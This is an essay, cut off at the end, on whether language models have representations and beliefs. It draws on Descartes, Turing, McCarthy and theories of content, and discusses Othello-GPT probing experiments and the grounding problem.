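# Machine Representations, Belief Revision and Acting on Ideas: How Far the Comparison with Human Minds Holds

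## The claim, and the machines it is made about

Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked whether a machine could think. One version of the question is whether a machine can take in an idea, come to believe it and behave differently as a result. Anyone who answers yes is making several claims. The machine must have representations, which are internal states that stand for something, guide its behaviour accordingly and can be wrong. These must resemble human representations closely enough to make the comparison worthwhile. Some of them must be beliefs, which the machine revises in response to new information. Finally, its behaviour must change because of the idea's content, not because of some side effect of receiving it.

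Most of the current debate is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Older programs that work on explicit sentences and rules make a useful contrast, because anyone can read those sentences and rules.

### Five claims in one

A woman who eats chicken most days hears an argument that chickens on factory farms suffer badly, that it is wrong to pay for suffering just to enjoy a taste, and that it is therefore wrong to buy the chicken. She thinks the argument over and stops buying chicken. All five parts of the claim are true of her, but each part can be true without the next being true.

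| Part of the claim | In her case | A case where it holds and the next part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | She has states that stand for chickens, farms and suffering | Her dog has a state that stands for the meat on the plate, but nothing much like her idea of a farm |
| Likeness to human representations | Her concepts match those of the person arguing with her | A student grasps the argument well enough to summarise it and believes none of it |
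| Belief | She takes it as true that buying chicken is harmless | Her brother believes the same, hears the argument, cannot fault it and carries on believing |
| Revision | She drops that belief for its opposite | A friend changes his mind and orders the chicken anyway |
| Conduct that follows the content | She stops buying chicken because of the reason the argument gave | |

Researchers have looked for the last two parts in real people. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a related video and met for a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group, according to UC Riverside (2020). The meat group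 also bought less meat, on a measure that did not rely on self-reports.

Opinion and conduct changed together there, at least for the group as a whole, but they don't always. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* summarises a survey of professors in which almost 60% of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19.6% of professors outside philosophy. The groups differed much less in what they ate.

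Even when people's conduct does change, the argument may not have caused the change. A student who gives up meat because farm footage disgusted him has not acted on the argument. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a follow-up by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, describes a study in which 730 students read the same case for vegetarianism but only half were shown footage. This helps to separate the effect of the argument from that of the footage. Similarly, when a machine's output changes after someone gives it a reason, we can't tell from the change alone whether the reason caused it.

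### Descartes, Craik and Turing

In 1637 Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, imagined machines built to look and act like people and proposed two tests for telling them apart from us. First, he argued, a machine might speak when touched in a particular place, or even cry out that it was hurt, but it could never vary its words to give a fitting reply to whatever anyone said. Second, it would fail at some tasks however well it did others, because it would need a particular arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason can be used in every situation. These failures would show that the machine acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

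Language models challenge Descartes's speech test, which treats apt speech as a sign that the speaker acts from knowledge. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these systems converse fluently on virtually any topic and reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It is still open whether a system can speak aptly without acting from knowledge.

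In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) gave an account of thought that left room for machines. In this account, a person translates outside events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into events, as when an engineer builds a bridge to a design. Kelvin's tide predictor, a device of pulleys and levers, does much the same. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies into one that closely follows the water level at a given place. Craik called what the device and the tide share a "relation-structure", and he suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, on which it can try out alternatives before risking any of them. The tide predictor also shows how little the first part of the claim establishes by itself, since the device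 models the tide but hardly anyone would credit it with beliefs about the tide.

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) answered the objection that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. He replied that when a machine is solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, it is natural to call the equation its subject matter. In the same sense, a machine can be its own subject matter, since it can help write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its behaviour. Turing deliberately limited his reply to showing that self-directed computation is possible, and did not address whether such computation amounts to thought.

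Turing also considered what happens when someone "injects" an idea into a machine. The machine might respond briefly and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Or it might respond with more and more activity, like an atomic pile above critical size when a neutron enters it. He thought most human minds respond in the first way, while a few develop a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do so too, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

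Turing was more definite about teaching. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so a machine needs a language to learn much. He sketched how a statement might then lead to action. The machine stores "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true" as established facts. From these it derives the command to do its homework, and it is built to carry out any command it has classed as established.

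### Symbolic programs: the advice taker

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1958) turned this thought into a design in *Programs with Common Sense*, a symposium paper printed the following year. He proposed an "advice taker", a program whose behaviour people could improve merely by making statements to it. He contrasted it with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved by adjusting the weights it gave to various features of a position. He thought no scheme of that kind could discover an abstract principle of play, and that a program that is to learn one "must first be capable of being told it".

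His worked example is a trip to the airport. The program holds sentences in a formal language, among them:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), which place the traveller and the car
- walkable(home), which makes the home a place one can cross on foot
- want(at(I, airport)), which sets the goal

The program also has rules. One is, in effect, that if x is walkable, y and z are both in x, and I am at y, then I can walk from y to z. With home as x, desk as y and car as z, the program derives that I can walk from the desk to the car. A similar rule covers driving across the county to the airport. Under a last, general rule, if a sequence of steps leads from the present situation to a wanted one, the program should do the first step. It therefore concludes do(go(desk, car, walking)), and drawing that conclusion starts the walk.

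In a symbolic program of this kind, anyone can trace how a statement leads to an action. If someone deletes walkable(home), the deduction fails at a step that is easy to find. But McCarthy described no procedure for withdrawing at(car, home) if the program was later told that the car was at a garage, so it could accept new sentences but couldn't sensibly revise old ones.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who heard the paper, called it half-baked and raised a different objection. A machine with millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the few that matter, and he doubted that any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy himself held that any intelligence the program might have would lie in the procedures that choose its premises, but he had only a tentative sketch of them, so the objection applied to the most important part of his proposal. Bar-Hillel also complained that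 the symbol "at" does not behave like the English word. McCarthy answered that it was only a convenient mnemonic for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. The reply is fair, but it means that the symbol stood for location because McCarthy had decided it should.

### Language models

A language model is an artificial neural network, and nobody stores sentences in it by hand. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output on. The weights last from one use to the next. Activations are the numbers the units compute while handling a particular input, and a new input produces new ones.

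Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adjusts that vector in the light of other tokens. The mechanism that does this, attention, computes for each token a mixture of information from the others, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", to take an example from Millière and Buckner, attention allows the vector for "it" to pick up information from "class". After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given all those so far:

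P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Software selects one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The weights come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm processes trillions of words of text and code in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot by training it on sample exchanges, then on people's rankings of its answers, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless.

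The context window is the limited span of text a model can take into account at once. It holds the current conversation and any documents the user supplies. Many current models also write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This working goes into the context window, so later tokens can depend on it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites earlier work in which otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks became learnable once the training text spelled out each step in this way.

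There are therefore two ways to give a language model an idea. A developer can train the model on it, which changes the weights and has a lasting effect. A user can type it into the context window, which changes the activations but not the weights. Typing comes close to what McCarthy wanted, because the user does not need to know how the model works internally. But the typed sentence is not added to a list of premises with known rules for using them, so nobody can print such a list to find out what the model believes. The model's conduct consists of the text it produces, including commands that other software may carry out.

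### Performance, competence and the redescription fallacy

People judge language models mostly by what they get right, because so little about them can be observed directly. Cognitive scientists separate performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the ability behind it. Millière and Buckner argue that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it. A model may succeed because the test questions were in its training text, or because the right answers happen to correlate with some superficial pattern. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case in 1981, a machine that converses intelligently by looking up every input in a gigantic table of possible exchanges. Language models don't work like that, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Still,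 they sometimes do much worse when a tester merely rewords the task. Failure can also mislead, because a model may have the ability but fail for an unrelated reason.

Researchers studying grammar have tested what lies behind a model's correct answers. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A correct choice might come from a shallow heuristic, so researchers trained models only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent, then tested them on sentences that separated the two. The models still made the verb agree. Other researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and its agreement got worse. This second result is more informative than a high test score because it ties the behaviour to a particular internal state.

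Some critics think there is no need to examine a language model because it only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. The inference overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped brains for reproductive success, but brains can still do geometry. Their earlier *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same charge against critics who dismiss a model as mere statistics or linear algebra. Grzankowski's *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) likewise accepts that engineers build and train the models through next-token prediction, but denies that this is all there is to them.

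Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, finds such dismissals "often too quick" but sees some merit in them. He argues that a mechanical description and a psychological one can both be true of the same system, though some psychological concepts may depend more heavily than belief and desire do on how the machinery works.

The training objective still matters. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* traces certain failures to next-token training itself rather than to the design of the network, and warns that good predictors may still be poor planners. An argument from training to a limit can therefore be sound if someone shows the limit in trained models, but it is a fallacy to infer the limit from the training objective alone.

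### What an argument from analogy can show

Much of the case for machine belief rests on comparison with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they are similar in some further way. Such arguments usually give their conclusions some support but do not make them certain. In this case, the argument is that people have features A, B and Q, and the machine has A and B, so the machine probably has Q. How probable this is depends on whether A and B have anything to do with Q.

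The two systems need not share materials. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements. A computer's lack of neurons therefore does not by itself rule out the comparison, just as a lack of water did not rule out the tide predictor as a model of the tides. But Craik added that every working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it models. A sensible comparison therefore lists the known similarities, the known differences and what is still unknown.

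Suppose a language model is given the argument about chicken and afterwards plans menus without chicken. Like a person, it met the argument in words, and its later output fits the conclusion. Among other differences, it doesn't eat, and it learned from vastly more words than any child hears. Its training on human writing is especially important, because that training would lead us to expect human-sounding talk about beliefs whether or not the model had any. The same talk would be far stronger evidence of belief if it came from a creature that had never met people. The unknowns include whether the model has a state that represents the birds' suffering, and whether that state works as a belief.

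*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes between using an analogy to suggest that an object may have a new property and using it to support the belief that it does. The comparison with people is useful for the first purpose. Supporting the belief requires checking the unknowns, a few of which are easy to check. For example, one could give the model an argument as long and fervent as the original but obviously flawed, and see whether it still removes chicken from the menus.

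## What makes an internal state a representation

We need to know what counts as a representation before we can tell whether the model that took chicken off its menus has a state that represents the birds' suffering. Everything a neural network produces has internal causes, and engineers often call any of these causes a representation. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word more strictly, though they disagree about exactly what qualifies.

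### What the word has to explain

The philosopher William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should be able to say what it does as a representation, beyond what it does as a cause. He called this the job description challenge. If calling the state a representation explains nothing beyond what a causal account of the system already explains, we can do without the word. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's complaint that people who study neural networks now apply the term to anything causally relevant to the processing, which Ramsey called "an utterly vacuous outlook".

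Yetman's own answer is that representations explain robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. An account of its nerves and muscles would differ each time, but if the squirrel represents its goal and the layout of the garden, a single explanation covers every case.

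Carrying information is not enough to make an internal state a representation. A botanist can read a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree uses the rings to keep track of its age, so they don't represent anything for the tree.

A thermostat comes closer, but it is a marginal case at best. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip carries information about the temperature, and the heating depends on that information. The strip can even go wrong, since a lamp beside it will keep the heating off in a cold room. But this is a mistake only because the makers meant the strip to track the temperature of the room, not of the air beside the lamp. Besides, saying that the strip bent and closed the switch explains the heating about as well as saying that it represented the room as cold.

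Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state to be a representation. The state must carry information about some feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state must play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The last condition stops a state from representing everything it carries information about. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works as well as about the streets, but it does not represent the ink to a walker, because the walker's behaviour towards ink does not depend on the map. A thermostat arguably meets all four conditions, so they are fairly easy to satisfy.

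### The frog and the bee

Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to show that neither correlation nor effect on behaviour is enough for representation. A state in the frog's nervous system makes it snap at flies, but occasionally a bee causes the same state. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee, although we would naturally say that it mistook the bee for a fly. A state that cannot be wrong is only an effect of its causes, as a bruise is an effect of a blow. The main naturalistic theories, which explain representation in terms of physical processes, all have to explain how the frog can be mistaken.

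Fred Dretske began with information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give his definition: under suitable background conditions, a state carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | state) = 1

By this standard, a state that bees sometimes cause never carried the information that a fly was there. If we relax the standard so that the state only has to make p more likely, it carries information about flies, bees, small dark objects and perhaps warm weather, and we have no basis for choosing the fly as what it represents. Dretske proposed that the state represents what it carried information about while the animal was learning. Critics replied that a bee would also have set off the state during learning if one had flown past.

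Jerry Fodor proposed deciding what a thought is about by asking which of its causal links depend on others. A cleverly painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras cause that thought, whereas zebras would cause it even if nobody had ever painted a mule. The thought is therefore about zebras. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents anything small, dark and moving, including a bee. One might say that bees set it off only because flies do, but flies themselves set it off only because they are small, dark and moving.

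Fodor also required representations to affect behaviour in the patterns of ordinary reasoning, as when someone who thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry picks up an umbrella. This causal role distinguishes representations from reflexes, but it does not determine what they are about, since two different subject matters can fit the same pattern of causes and effects.

Ruth Millikan appealed to function, which allows for error because what a state is for can differ from what causes it. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that stops pumping has failed to perform its function. In the same way, natural selection preserved the frog's state because the snaps it triggered brought in food. The state is supposed to occur when there is food in front of the frog. When a bee triggers it, the state is false, even if all the frog's nerves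 are working properly.

Appealing to function does not settle which cases are errors, however. Karen Neander argued that selection gave a state in toads the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects. On this view, a toad whose state responds to a bee has made no mistake. The disagreement is partly about which mechanism to examine. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that Neander emphasises the mechanism that produces the representation, while Millikan emphasises the one that uses it. A further objection is that function depends on history. If a frog formed by chance, identical to a real one atom for atom, its states would represent nothing, although it would catch just as many flies.

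Shea holds that a state can be linked to what it represents by correlation, as the frog's state is to flies, or by structural correspondence, as when distances on a map match distances on the ground. Structural correspondences are easy to find, since with enough ingenuity one could match the cracks in a ceiling to the streets of some town. Shea therefore requires that the system exploit the link and depend on it for success at a task that selection or learning has stabilised. The link between the frog's state and food explains how the frog stays alive, which favours Millikan's view. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that structure alone cannot determine what a state refers to, because several sets of things can share the same structure.

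Frances Egan takes a more deflationary view. She holds that a computational theory describes a mathematical function and the states that compute it, and that talk of flies is a gloss we add to connect the computation with the behaviour we want to explain. Egan therefore does not have to find a hidden fact that settles whether the frog's state represents a fly or a small dark moving thing. The drawback is that whether the frog was wrong depends partly on what we want to explain.

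### Three tests for a neural network

Harding wanted criteria that supporters of different theories could use, with an experiment to test each one. By these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the feature. In another example of subject–verb agreement, a model has to continue "The man with the children" with "is", and the hypothesis is that it represents the subject as singular.

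The first step is to see whether anyone can read the number of the subject from the activations. Researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict singular or plural from them. They then try the probe on new sentences. Harding connects the result to a standard measure of information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

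Here Z is the subject's grammatical number, singular or plural, and h stands for the activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before one knows the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's average loss, a penalty for putting probability on the wrong answer, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). An average loss of 0.1 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about number.

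The model may not use that information, so the second step is to erase it and see how the output changes. Say the model originally gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using the information, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. Harding stresses that the output must get worse in the expected way. If the model switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its answer might be worse, but the verb would still have the right grammatical number. The erasure must also leave other information alone. If it scrambled the grammatical structure of the sentence, agreement would get worse for a different reason. Researchers can check this by training probes for other features, but they can never check every feature, so the evidence is always a matter of degree.

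The third step is to test what caused a mistake. Suppose the model continues with "are" where "is" would be correct, and the probe classifies the activations as plural. Researchers then shift the activations until the probe classifies them as singular, and run the later layers. If the model now produces "is", the wrong value probably caused the wrong verb. If it still produces "are", the mistake has another cause, perhaps how the later layers use the value.

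Even this last test depends on the assumption that "plural" was the wrong value for the state. Millière and Buckner argue that no experiment of this kind can supply the standard of correctness by itself. The standard has to come from a theory of content, usually one that appeals to the state's function. For grammar, the function is easy to find because training to predict the next token favours states that track the subject's number.

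Yetman's *Representation in large language models* leaves misrepresentation out of its conditions for representation. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that a walker who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, so neither explains anything until we know how the system uses the representation. He is right about the walker, but a map that puts a street in the wrong place is wrong however anyone uses it. If we leave out that kind of error, we can't say that a frog has mistaken a bee for a fly.

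### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of such tests is on a small model that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board and cannot be determined from the previous move alone.

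Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which players can place a disc. The researchers gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On games it had not seen in training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

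*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a crow that calls out moves, nearly all of them legal, while you play Othello. You then find that the crow has laid out two kinds of seed in a grid that matches your board. It now seems unlikely that the crow is only mimicking. To be sure that it relies on the seeds, though, you would have to move one and check whether its call changes.

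Li and colleagues looked for the state of the board in the model's activations, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the model's best layer. Most of this improvement came from what the model had learned, rather than from the more powerful probe working out the board for itself from traces of the moves, because the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

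They then moved a seed. To make the activations x stand for a slightly different board B′, they changed them step by step according to the rule

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p(x) is the probe's reading of the board, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. In effect, they nudged the activations until the probe reported one square differently, for example black instead of white. They had to repeat the change in each later layer, because the next layer tended to restore the original value.

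The predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, the model made on average 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. If its predictions had not changed, the average would have been 2.68. The researchers also tried 1,000 positions that no sequence of legal moves can reach. There the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for unchanged predictions. These impossible positions are the most informative part of the experiment because they count against the view that the activations merely stand for the list of moves so far. No list of legal moves leads to such a position, yet the model's predictions suited it.

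A later result strengthened the case for a board representation, but the model seems to classify pieces by whether they belong to the current player, not by whether they are black or white. According to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, other researchers trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. The probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards, and changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

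### One board model or a bag of heuristics

Millière and Buckner describe research suggesting that the model works out the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a tidy procedure. These heuristics are a large collection of independent and sometimes conflicting local rules whose combined effect is usually right. Singh and colleagues quote one such rule, which researchers found in a single neuron: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the other player's.

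Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons they studied in one layer, compact rules accounted for more than 70% of the variation in each neuron's activity. They then switched off neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs. On most squares, the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern did. The rules therefore account for part of the model's computation, but not all of it. The paper also mentions circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and do not follow rules of this kind.

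The bag of heuristics is evidence against a single coherent algorithm, but only a weak argument against representation. The rule about A4 updates what the network has recorded about particular squares, and many of the other rules take the state of the board as input. People also use rough local rules, and a chess player who checks only the nearby squares before moving still represents those squares.

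Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends on the definition. Millière and Buckner define a minimal world model as a representation that preserves the structure of some environment and affects behaviour, and they count Othello-GPT as a paradigm case. One stronger definition requires the model to respect the constraints of the whole domain, which a bag of conflicting rules may fail to do. Another requires a system to use its model offline, trying out possible futures before it acts, much as Craik imagined. Millière and Buckner see no evidence that Othello-GPT does this, and it would be surprising if it did, since the researchers never trained it to win.

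*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the reconstructed board applies only to the domain on which the model was trained, and lacks the mechanism that generates the moves. The first point fairly limits what anyone can conclude about chatbots. The second is weaker for the random games, where the mechanism was to pick any legal move. Othello-GPT learned to spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves, which is about as close to that mechanism as a predictor can come.

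The theories of content agree on more in this case than they did about the frog:

- On Dretske's approach, the accurate probes show that the activations carry information about the board. This is the easiest condition to meet, since even an untrained network keeps some information about the moves.
- Fodor's demand for causal powers is met by the interventions. His demand for something like ordinary reasoning is less secure, because a bag of local rules only partly resembles a player working out what is legal.
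- On a selected-function view such as Millikan's, training takes the place of evolution. It kept the states that tracked the board because they led to legal moves, so a state that marks an opponent's disc as one's own is false. Someone may object that training selected only for prediction, but that is the redescription fallacy again.
- Shea's condition fits best, because the model's success depends on a match between its internal states and the board. Yet another game with the same structure would fit those states equally well, so their structure alone does not make them about Othello.
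- For Egan, talk of the board is a helpful gloss on the computation, and the interventions show how helpful it is.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's case for language models

Goldstein and Levinstein extend the argument from Othello to language models in general. They take five conditions from the leading theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy all five, so their conclusion does not depend on which of these theories is correct.

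| Condition | Some of the evidence they cite | A limit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 | A probe can find information that the model never uses |
| Those states cause behaviour | Researchers traced steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for rhyming words active before it wrote the line that leads up to them | Each trace follows one particular input |
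| Their effects resemble ordinary reasoning | GPT-4 judged whether something counts as a mop from its design, shape and use, much as people do | Models that learn "A is B" can fail on "B is A" |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | After examples linking names for reds to numerical colour values, GPT-3 could place blues as well | This test looked at answers, not at activations |
| A selection process produced them | Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce error | Pretraining selects for plausible text, not for truth |

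They acknowledge that training differs from evolution in that mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm changes the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. They think this makes no difference to function, since either process gives a sense in which a state can do its job well or badly. That seems right. The frog's response to the bee is an error because of what the state was selected for, and it would still be an error if the mutations behind that state had been less random.

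They also accept that a system can meet some of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, meets some of them to a degree, and they argue only that language models do so more fully. The conclusion that language models have representations is therefore modest by itself, and it leaves open how rich the representations are and whether any of them is a belief.

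A bigger gap in the argument is that the five rows of the table draw on four different models, several of them now old, and on different states within them. Evidence that one state carries information, another causes behaviour and a third has the right structure does not show that any single state does all three. The Othello-GPT evidence is persuasive because researchers tested the same board representation in several ways. In a large chatbot, researchers have to test each feature this way, and the evidence is good for grammatical number but thinner for most of what people talk about.

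For the chicken argument, researchers would have to find a state that showed whether the model classed an animal as suffering. They would then have to change that state, without disturbing what the model had recorded about price, taste or the user's wishes, and see whether the menus changed. They would also need cases in which the state was wrong and correcting it corrected the advice. Even then, a sceptic could say that the state represents a pattern in how people write about animals rather than anything that happens to a bird.

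## Whether states learned from text are about the world

A sceptic might say that a language model represents how people write about chickens, not the chickens themselves. This objection raises the grounding problem, which is how a system's symbols or internal states could be about things in the world when the system has dealt only with other symbols. The problem affects every later part of the claim about machines, because a model with no states about chickens can't believe that they suffer, or change its mind about whether they do.

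### The dictionary and the octopus

Stevan Harnad posed the problem for symbolic programs in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his illustration, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more unfamiliar shapes, never to the things the shapes stand for. McCarthy's advice taker likewise could connect its symbol "at" only to other symbols.

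Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) devised a version that suits language models. Two English speakers live on separate islands after a shipwreck and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut or a tree, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.

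Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail when someone asked it, for instance, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they suppose instead that the castaways might never notice the change. That still leaves the question of whether the octopus's signals mean anything beyond what the castaways read into them. For language models, the argument that they don't can be put like this:

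1. A word or an internal state has meaning only if something connects it to the world outside language.
2. A system's words and states have that connection only if the system's own learning supplied it.
3. A language model's learning connects words only to other words.
4. Therefore, a language model's words and states mean nothing beyond what readers read into them.

Bender and Koller also define meaning partly by what a speaker intends to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière set that requirement aside, but intentions come up again in one of the replies.

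### The map and the mapmaker

The conclusion allows a model's words to have meaning for the people who read them. In philosophers' terms, it allows the words derived intentionality but not original intentionality. A map of Paris has derived intentionality, since it is about the city only because a mapmaker drew it to stand for Paris and other people read it that way. The mapmaker's belief that the Seine runs through Paris has original intentionality, because it is about the river whether or not anyone interprets it.

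Original intentionality does not require first-hand contact. The mapmaker's beliefs are about Paris even if she has never been there and learned everything from travellers. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which most people have never been near but can still think about. So a language model's reliance on human writers does not by itself show that its intentionality is only derived.

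### Borrowing reference from other speakers

One reply is to reject premise 2, that the system's own learning must supply the connection. This reply relies on a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this theory, someone names a thing, other people pick up the name, and later speakers can refer to the thing even if they know little about it, because a chain of use leads back to the first naming. For example, a boy who thinks that Marie Curie discovered penicillin has a false belief about Curie, not a true one about Alexander Fleming.

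Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this theory to language models. The training text is full of names that already belong to such chains. If a model counts as part of the linguistic community, its use of "Curie" can refer to Curie, however little contact it has had with her. The octopus's messages could likewise be about coconuts if the octopus counts as part of that community.

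But Kripke also required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. For example, if a woman who has heard of the physicist calls her cat Curie, the name's history leads back to the physicist, but she uses it to talk about the cat. It is unclear whether a language model can form such an intention, an objection that Millière and Buckner trace to Ostertag (2025).

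Koch (2025) argues that a model's design takes the place of an intention to refer, because engineers build the model to reproduce the patterns in its training text, and so it keeps using names as people used them. Pepp (2025) argues that reference doesn't require such an intention, drawing on cases in which people refer to something involuntarily and on children's use of language. Koch's answer is plausible when a user asks about the discovery of radium. It is less helpful when a user mentions a cat called Curie and the model writes a story about it, because continuity with past usage doesn't determine whether the name refers to the cat or the physicist.

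Others claim less for the models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend bibliotechnism, the view that language models are a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning from the human texts that shaped them, just as a photocopied letter means whatever the original meant. Borg (2025) also thinks that a model's words can have their ordinary meanings, through deference to the people who use the language, although the model lacks original intentionality.

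If bibliotechnism is right, a chatbot's sentence about chickens can be true or false in the way a map can be accurate or inaccurate. That is enough to reject the conclusion for the model's words. Belief requires more, because a photocopier can also produce meaningful pages about chickens, and nobody thinks it has a state about them.

### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald found a difficulty, which they call the novel reference problem, for views like their own. Language models seem able to introduce new names, including for things they have just made, such as parts of a picture built from typed characters. Suppose a model draws an animal with typed characters and calls the tuft on its tail a "dworple". Nobody has used the word before, so no chain of earlier uses connects it to the tuft.

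Lederman and Mahowald respond by adding interpretationism to their view. On interpretationism, a model has beliefs and intentions if the most manageable explanation of its behaviour attributes them to it, and these can include the intention to name the tuft. This is a large addition, because the theory's attraction was that it explained meaning without giving the model a mind. Pepp suggests that it would be enough for a model to have a particular object in mind, a more primitive ability that it might exercise when it processes its input and its own output.

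Suppose the model were asked to draw the animal again without its dworple, and it left out only the tuft. It would then be hard to maintain that the reader supplies the reference on seeing the new word beside the tuft, because the model would have connected the two before anyone interpreted the second picture. This would fit Pepp's suggestion better than the interpretationist one, since keeping track of an object takes much less than a set of beliefs and intentions. It would leave the octopus argument largely untouched, because the picture is text in the model's context window, so the model has dealt with the tuft directly, as it never has with a coconut.

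### Meaning as a role among concepts

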